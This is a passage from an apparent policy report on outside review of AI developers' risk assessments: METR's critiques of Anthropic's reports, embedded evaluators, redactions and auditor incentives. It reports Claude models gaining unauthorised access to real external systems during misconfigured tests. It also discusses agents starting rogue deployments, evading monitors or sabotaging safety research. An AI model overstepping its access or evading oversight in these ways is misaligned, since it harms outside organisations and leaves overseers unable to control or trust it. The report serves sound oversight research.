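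METR also found an assumption that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic meant its assessment to apply to later models under certain conditions, and METR thought one of these should cover customers, because the model might have more opportunity for sabotage at another major AI developer that used Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than at Anthropic. A reader with enough time to look for missing assumptions could make this objection without any confidential material.

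METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its other major objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

### A staff survey as evidence of low risk

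METR examined that survey closely in its next review, which began on 6 March 2026 and appeared in May. The review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, might develop faster than anyone could make it safe.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace one of its entry-level researchers and was therefore not close to fully automating AI research. Because Anthropic understood that field best and used it as an early indicator for others, it concluded that the risk from automated research in any field was very low. Anthropic would once have relied on tests to show that the model could not replace a researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of them, so they could no longer measure how much further its abilities went. The company turned mainly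 to a survey of 16 employees instead.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. At first, five of the 16 employees gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

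Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, a summary of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research. This material allowed METR to see problems that were not visible in the published summary.

| Problem with the survey | METR's rating | What METR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer covered every probability below 50 per cent | Significant | An option such as "below 1 per cent", or a free choice of percentage |
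| Employees may misjudge what AI can do in their own work | Significant | Other evidence as well, such as trends in the efficiency of algorithms |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | An accurate count |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | A larger sample, with details of how long each person had used the model |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Neutral wording |
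| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | No specific remedy |

The survey's answer options alone prevented it from supporting the conclusion. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 45 per cent or at 1 per cent. A 45 per cent chance that the model could soon replace a researcher is far from "very low". The employees might well have chosen a much lower figure if the survey had offered one.

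The sample was also small. Fifteen unanimous answers from a random sample would still be compatible with about 18 per cent of all staff disagreeing, by the arithmetic used earlier for the coding agent's tests. METR rated this only a minor issue, which seems right, because surveying 200 employees would have given Anthropic a much more precise measure of staff opinion but wouldn't have shown whether that opinion of the model was correct.

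METR had experience with the problem of *calibration*, or whether people's estimates match reality. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effects on their work. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a new model could judge the most it might achieve with better tools. An employee who has used a model for two weeks knows roughly what it does now, but the survey asked about the best anyone could get out of it over the next three months.

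The survey also made it fairly clear which answer its designers expected. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and employees were told at the start that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached that tier. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to Anthropic stating the survey's purpose, but thought the framing could lead employees to understate the model's capabilities.

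The follow-up conversations had a similar weakness. Anthropic checked whether the five employees who gave worrying answers had misunderstood the question, but it didn't check the eleven who gave reassuring ones, so any misunderstanding among them would have stayed in the results. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of what they said.

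The argument would have failed even with better answers, because it overlooked that AI can speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers completely. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people choose what to study. Suppose choosing takes a tenth of a research team's time and AI reduces the other nine tenths to almost nothing. The team could then complete nearly ten times as many projects, provided it had enough computing power. The danger Anthropic was worried about would exist even if every employee truthfully answered that the model could not replace a researcher.

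The step from AI research to other fields also rested on the assumption that automation would show up in AI research first. METR thought this was likely, but Anthropic had not argued for it, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It still accepted that the risk was very low. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not automate research in the key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had done so.

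This is a reasonable way to judge the risk in May, but it would have been little help in deciding in February whether to release the model. Much of the decisive evidence did not exist until customers had used the model for months. If the model had been more dangerous than Anthropic thought, the evidence would have been an accident during those months.

### What Anthropic changed

METR again produced two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that took account of two revisions it expected from Anthropic. The first concerned one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted, who never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. It expected Anthropic to make clear that only 15 people had given the reassuring answer. METR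 also expected Anthropic to add "modest" to its description of the improvements in tools, because the survey had asked only about modest improvements and the report made the result sound slightly broader.

In its updated review, METR withdrew both objections and had no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but its verdict on the argument did not change. Anthropic could resolve those two objections by editing a few sentences, but the others required new evidence. The survey still could not distinguish a 45 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance, and Anthropic still had not addressed partial automation. METR promised another review if the published revisions differed in any way that affected its opinion.

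### A lighter review of the August report

By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity point of view, notes. METR published a review of the report's misalignment section in October, with access to much less material than before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged them before it promised outside evaluators broader access.

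A reviewer who has only the report can test how its eight claims fit together, but not whether the underlying facts are true. For the third claim, for example, Anthropic argued that it was very unlikely that a model had severe misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere and was still unknown to the company. It gave four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it had trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment. A reviewer can ask whether these reasons are independent or whether the same blind spot could affect all four. Anthropic acknowledged, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR had raised a similar objection in March.

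Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions. METR had far more information for two publications in November, including extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

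### Four developers in one assessment

In all these reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR looked for flaws in it. In a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR instead built the argument itself, using evidence supplied by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also assessed the companies' internal use of AI as a whole rather than a single model.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* summarises this material for the four companies together, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. Readers therefore can't tell whether one company was more forthcoming than another.

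METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

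That is compatible with the verdict on Opus 4.6 from the same weeks, though it sounds more alarming. A small group of unauthorised agents that somebody finds and shuts down is a serious incident, not a catastrophe. The findings differ mostly because the questions did. Anthropic had asked how likely its model was to contribute to a catastrophe, and could answer "very low". METR asked about an earlier step towards one, where the answer was more worrying and readers could more easily see how things might get worse.

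The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on METR's usual terms, but they could influence it in other ways. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before agreeing to the use of its confidential information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and METR mentioned such redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions.

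### How far to trust the results

METR said of its 2025 review that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that METR's own practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Reviews like this can't test a company's honesty because they depend on it. A dishonest company could have misled METR without forging anything, by choosing which sample transcripts to hand over or summarising awkward conversations in its own favour. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and it volunteered several facts that weakened its own case.

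Even an honest company can tell reviewers only what it knows. In July 2026 Anthropic announced three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

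So when METR asked its two dozen questions about that model in February and March, Anthropic did not yet know about one of the most relevant things an early version of it had done, and even fully candid answers could not have disclosed it. Preparing raw records for an outsider later revealed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but it again comes from the company.

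The public record also depends heavily on one reviewer, METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too little independence. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic.

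The May review counts against the harshest version of this criticism. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to announce that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, especially under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. But METR has yet to disagree publicly with Anthropic's view that the current risk of catastrophe is low. That may be because the view is correct, but readers have not yet seen what METR would do, or what Anthropic would allow it to publish, if the risk were high. A second reviewer could also cover areas that METR did not. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and a team with that expertise could have reviewed them and examined the assumption that AI research gives early warning for other fields.

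More reviewers would still face a problem that *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes as more basic. AI companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies can fix part of this before the science matures. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR noted that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. If Anthropic had stated a limit before running the tests, METR could have checked the results against it.

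## Reviewers inside the company and what they may publish

An *embedded reviewer* is an outsider who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. METR's earlier reviews depended on the documents and answers that Anthropic chose to send. An embedded reviewer can open the original records and question the engineers who made them. The public still sees only what the reviewer writes, and the company will want to keep its trade secrets out of it, so readers need to know who controls the text.

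On 14 October 2026, METR set out its approach to risk assessment, including what it may tell readers about redactions. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

### Who gets in and what they can open

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a detailed Japanese news report on the terms, Anthropic withholds customer data, material under lawyer-client privilege and the models' architecture (their internal design).

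Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak details by accident, and because those details seldom matter to a risk assessment. When they do, Anthropic can approve an exception. This seems reasonable, since a reviewer of the coding agent would need to know which changes the monitors skip much more than how many layers the model has.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six METR reviewers as they would with a colleague who works on misalignment. It doesn't require them to answer questions, so an engineer can probably decline to discuss a month that went badly. An enforceable contract separates the six from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This keeps secrets from spreading, but it also prevents most of METR from checking how the six interpreted the evidence.

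Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the reviewers' access better than their authority, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, while bank examiners work for a public supervisor that the bank cannot send away.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR also uses access and credits from AI companies for its other research and engineering. It therefore meets the financial condition more clearly than the operational one.

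### Who can veto or redact

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels, and so far only METR is at the third.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what a narrow investigation needs, as Anthropic decides | Anthropic must approve the text |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator can say publicly whether they were appropriate |
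| 3 | Access like an employee's, including a view of training and of safeguards at work | As at level 2 |

The most important change is that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, which it still had for METR's October review of the misalignment section. A company can influence a reviewer without ever using its veto, because the reviewer may soften a sentence to avoid having the whole document blocked.

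Redaction gives Anthropic considerable power because it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the set categories. METR can, however, state publicly what access it had. Under the approach it published in October, METR can also disclose whether a company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

The redaction terms METR reported in November look broader than those Anthropic announced. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from its assessment, and did not mention set categories. The work had begun in August, so an earlier contract may explain the difference, or the announced categories may be so wide that they cover nearly everything confidential. A reader who relied on the announcement would have expected Anthropic to have less control over redactions than it did.

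### Other evaluators and other developers

Anthropic named three more organisations. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. In July it published a trial review of the February report's treatment of the same subject, which METR had not covered. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material for that review and answered more than 70 questions over two months, but kept the right to veto or redact. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low but substantially uncertain.

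The consultancy Accenture will test models and safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but in the long run it would prefer funding from a pooled fund or government. It is also discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for part of their own embedded work, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

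Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each contract sets its own terms for access and reporting, so two reports by "embedded" reviewers may be based on very different levels of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December ways governments might help pay for embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent.

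OpenAI has tried something similar on a smaller scale. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week pilot in July and August in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research could read OpenAI's internal code, monitor settings and documentation. They interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's own use. The closest comparison for Google is the four-company pilot of early 2026.

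### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first large test of embedding reviewers in a company examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. This was roughly six person-months of work, compared with four for the outside review of Google DeepMind's case. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

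On 5 November METR published an assessment of the acceleration and a review of what Anthropic had said about it in the August risk report. In the assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on *well-specified tasks*, those with a clear goal and a clear measure of success, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one growth rate to the earlier period and another to the months since October 2025, then compared them. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

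| Analysis | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it used to make in nearly two. But the estimate depends heavily on the method, and at the bottom of the range, 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration. The figure is lower when METR includes every developer, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The first explanation would probably mean that 1.9 overstates the change.

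METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The news coverage left out some of these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in its summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a model can improve quickly on those without improving as much at choosing which research question to pursue.

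### What Anthropic said about a factor of two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

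The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but a member of the public would have taken it to mean that the true figure was well below two, and could not have discovered the doubt behind it. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Competitors would have learned almost nothing extra from that wording, so the need to protect secrets does not explain the omission.

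METR's doubling and Anthropic's estimate measure different things, so the doubling does not prove the public sentence false. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that Anthropic was estimating how much faster its research went than it would have without AI. METR was comparing recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, progress without that contribution would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI is multiplying it by about 1.7. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since AI was already helping with research in the earlier period. The private version of the report is better evidence that the public wording was too confident.

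The wording mattered because METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the team at Anthropic. In Cotra's view, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

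On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement came five days after METR's publications, though the timing alone doesn't prove they caused it.

### What a reader can check

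METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for reaching them. METR had seen measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

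An outside reader is therefore in roughly this position:

| METR's claim | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has about doubled in speed | The spread of results across methods, and the trend among released models | The scores of unreleased models |
| AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration | That METR calls this a guess | How METR weighed the internal data and interviews |
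| No bottleneck is in sight that would stop further acceleration | Very little | The analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |
| The redactions protect confidential information | Anthropic's stated reason and METR's list of topics | That each removed passage fits the reason |

The first row is weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump when Anthropic released Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds the unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

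The claim about bottlenecks probably matters most for the future. A doubling might be temporary if research will soon run short of computing power, but the pace could keep increasing if nothing holds it back. Readers can see METR's conclusion about which is more likely, but almost none of its reasoning.

Even full access to the evidence would not settle every question. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. The public therefore relies on METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

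Redactions can also change how serious a risk appears. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's misalignment section, including examples of worrying behaviour and of the monitors' responses that Anthropic had removed from the public version. According to 春夏冬, the examples convinced them that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public text suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld passages.

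### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, particularly for people who fear that AI is advancing too fast. Suppose one new training method explained much of the speed-up. If METR described it well enough for readers to judge its effect, rival developers could copy it within months, and the report would have contributed to the acceleration it was meant to warn about.

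The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial advantage. A company could sincerely believe that publishing any of its commercially valuable secrets would be dangerous.

Cotra made the opposing argument in September, before either METR document appeared. She argued that the world does not yet have enough shared knowledge to write safety standards, and that hiring auditors to verify companies' claims is premature while those claims remain vague. She proposed that outsiders investigate the important questions as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the difficult questions for themselves.

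Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies would learn in detail how others train and monitor their models, which they seldom tell each other privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could take part in setting standards. The public could judge the evaluators, because it is hard to hide that an investigation was careless or too friendly to the company when its methods and evidence are public.

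The first of these benefits conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since Cotra wants competitors to learn from the published evidence. How much this matters depends on the subject. If Anthropic publishes a better way to catch an agent tampering with its monitors, other companies become safer and gain little speed. But evidence about what accelerates research can help a competitor for the same reason it is informative about risk.

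Cotra concedes that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which she cites as close to her ideal, included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code METR used. The practical dispute is over who should have to justify a redaction and how much detail to remove. Cotra's argument seems stronger for alignment and monitoring, where the company should have to show what harm publishing a passage would do. Anthropic has the better case for withholding the details of training methods, but not necessarily for withholding the direction or approximate size of their effect.

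### Three ways to limit the damage

METR already has the simplest remedy, the right to say that redactions mattered. Suppose an embedded reviewer finds that the monitors miss a certain kind of change by the coding agent, and the company removes the description so that nobody can exploit the gap. An undisclosed redaction would leave customers believing that the monitoring had passed review. If the reviewer can write that a withheld finding made the monitoring look weaker, customers can ask for a daily check of their invoices without knowing what the gap is.

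This right is most useful when reviewers can say whether the missing evidence made them more or less concerned. That tells a reader far more than a statement that some evidence is missing, and it usually reveals no technical detail. METR's table of withheld topics partly does this, but no disclosure of this kind lets a reader check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

A second evaluator could receive the same confidential material and write down its conclusions before seeing METR's. If METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and the second team said 40 per cent, the public would learn, without seeing any secrets, how much the estimate depends on judgment. Similar answers would be reassuring, although less so if both teams relied on the same summaries Anthropic prepared.

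The second reader needs the right skills as well as permission. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also said that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, so having a small team work on the company's own computers would be safer than circulating the file widely.

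Lawmakers could also serve as a second reader. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's assessment at all, but endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. There has also been a UK parliamentary request for the unredacted report. Lawmakers can demand answers that an evaluator cannot, but few could interpret training data without expert help, and they would be reading the evidence for a different purpose. They might find it easier to judge whether Anthropic had misled the public than whether METR's statistical estimate was sound.

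Releasing confidential evidence after a delay would let everyone check it. Many secrets lose their commercial value as technology advances. At the recent pace of releases, a company will replace today's model about three times within a year, and the old model's test scores and forecasts will be much less useful to rivals. Outsiders could then compare METR's judgments with the evidence behind them and with what happened afterwards.

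The disadvantage is that the evidence may arrive too late. If progress is twice as fast as before, a one-year delay covers what used to be two years of progress, and the important decisions about those models will already have been made. Some material will also stay dangerous for longer, such as a training method still in use or a weakness that nobody has fixed. When the company redacts an item, it should therefore set a release date or condition for that item, such as "when the successor model is public" or "30 days after we close the gap". The reviewer could publish these beside the list of withheld topics so that readers could see whether the company kept to them.

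## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

Reviewers have a reason to be lenient with a company that decides whether to rehire them, even if they have good access and are free to publish. METR took no fee for its autumn work at Anthropic, but most auditors can't work for free. Six large technology companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

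### What the auditor stands to lose

Suppose the company with the coding agent pays an outside firm $1 million a year to check its safety case, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit of moderate assurance. The firm concludes that the case is weak. If it reports this, it expects the company to replace it, and it would lose $5 million in fees over the next five years. If it approves the case, it keeps the fees unless somebody later exposes the mistake. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, a firm that cared only about money would report honestly only if exposure would cost it more than $100 million, because 5 per cent of $100 million is $5 million. A specialist firm worth $20 million does not have that much to lose.

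Auditors care about more than money, and some clients keep an auditor who criticizes them. But the public has to rely less on the auditor's character if the arrangement gives the auditor less to lose by reporting bad news, or makes a wrong approval easier to detect. The main arrangements differ as follows.

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the auditor | What the auditor loses by wrongly approving a case |
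|---|---|---|
| The developer hires and pays | The developer | Its reputation, if anyone finds out |
| The state licenses private verifiers, who compete for developers' business | The developer, by switching; the state, by ending the licence | Its licence, and with it all its clients |
| A pooled fund pays and assigns the auditor | The fund's managers | Later assignments from the fund |
| An insurer assesses the risk it is covering | The developer, but only by finding another insurer | Its own capital, up to the limit of the policy |
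| A public body does the work | No one at the developer; ministers or legislators can replace its leaders or cut its budget | Public trust, though its staff usually keep their jobs |

The usual defence of the first arrangement is that auditors protect their reputations. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that lobbies for AI audits, compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example shows that the penalty is real but may not be enough to deter auditors, since Andersen had far more to lose than Enron's fees and approved the accounts anyway. One likely reason is that the partners who handle a large client depend on it much more than their firm does. The collapse also came too late to help anyone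 who had relied on the accounts.

### Licences, pooled funds, insurers and public bodies

Under the second arrangement, the state sets the level of safety it wants and licenses *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) to certify developers against it. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces this idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep up. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should keep their standards current.

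The essay's main objection is that developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to please developers, some of whom will prefer a lenient verifier. Licensing discourages leniency because a verifier that loses its licence loses all its clients at once, and those clients may account for most of a specialist firm's value. But the state can only punish bad work it detects, so the licensing agency needs enough skill to repeat a sample of the audits.

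A pooled fund prevents developers from choosing their own auditors. Each developer pays in, and the fund's managers decide who audits whom. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can threaten to stop paying, and if developers appoint the managers, the conflict of interest passes from the auditors to the managers. A fund would be more robust if the law fixed each company's contribution for several years.

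The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. In an invented example, an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a claim for the full amount. It needs about $500,000 a year to cover that risk. If the true chance is 1 in 100, it needs $5 million. Believing a weak safety case then costs the insurer an average of $4.5 million a year, which gives it good reason to send its own engineers to check.

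That reason weakens as the possible harm grows. If an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer pays $500 million and other people bear the remaining 99 per cent. Insurers also set prices largely from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Insurance would probably work well for the retailer's wrong invoices, which are limited in size and common enough to price from past claims, but much less well for the catastrophic risks in Anthropic's reports.

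Under the last arrangement, the auditor depends on the government for money rather than on the developer. A public body may also be too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident it allowed but will seldom notice if it delays a useful product.

### How other industries divide the work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a pattern in nine existing auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, securities products, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, government contractors and power networks. The ninth is from the European Union and covers large online platforms.

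For each regime, they scored how uncertain and severe the risks were, how costly it was to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information was, how concentrated the market was, how rare the necessary skills were, and how much public attention there was. They then compared these scores with how much of the auditing a public body did. Public bodies did more where the risks were serious and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, a public body judges the evidence, shares the work of collecting it with the plants' own staff, and supervises the auditors. Radio devices are numerous, fairly harmless and easy to test, so private parties do most of the auditing.

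From this they derived a three-step rule:

1. **Criticality.** Decide whether the audit needs an independent auditor. It does if the risk is high or poorly understood, verification is costly, or the information is sensitive. Letting the audited company choose its own auditor is acceptable only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, skills and access for the work, or could acquire them at reasonable cost. A large number of audits that involve little sensitive information favours private firms.
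3. **Suitable auditors.** Choose the type of auditor that best fits the first two answers: a public body, a private auditor appointed by a public body, one chosen by the company, or the company's own staff.

Private auditors appear twice in that list because their incentives depend on who appoints them. Stein and colleagues expect auditors to be lenient when they want the company to reappoint them, and to do good work when they want a public body to reappoint them. But they add that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting.

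An experiment on auditor independence by Duflo and colleagues (2013) comes close to testing the effect of paying auditors from a pooled fund. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some industrial plants kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, while others had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central pool, with inspectors repeating some of the measurements. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the source of payment. Repeating a pollution measurement is also far easier than repeating a measurement of a model's tendency to deceive.

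Applied to AI, the three-step rule divides the work between public bodies and private firms. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, together with experts they appoint, take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as those to national security. Private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box tests, under public supervision. In this report's terms, a private firm could do most of a compliance audit but not a full argument review, which requires much deeper access and has no standardised method. A retailer's own check on a purchased billing agent is much less critical, so the retailer could sensibly hire any auditor it liked.

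The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether the divisions are effective. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works when the type of auditor fits the industry, and nine cases are too few to test that. An industry may also have public auditors for other reasons, such as one past accident or a well-staffed government department. The study's advice is best read as a summary of established practice in dangerous industries. It is still useful because AI developers choose their own auditors for work that other industries with similar risks would give to a public body.

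### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

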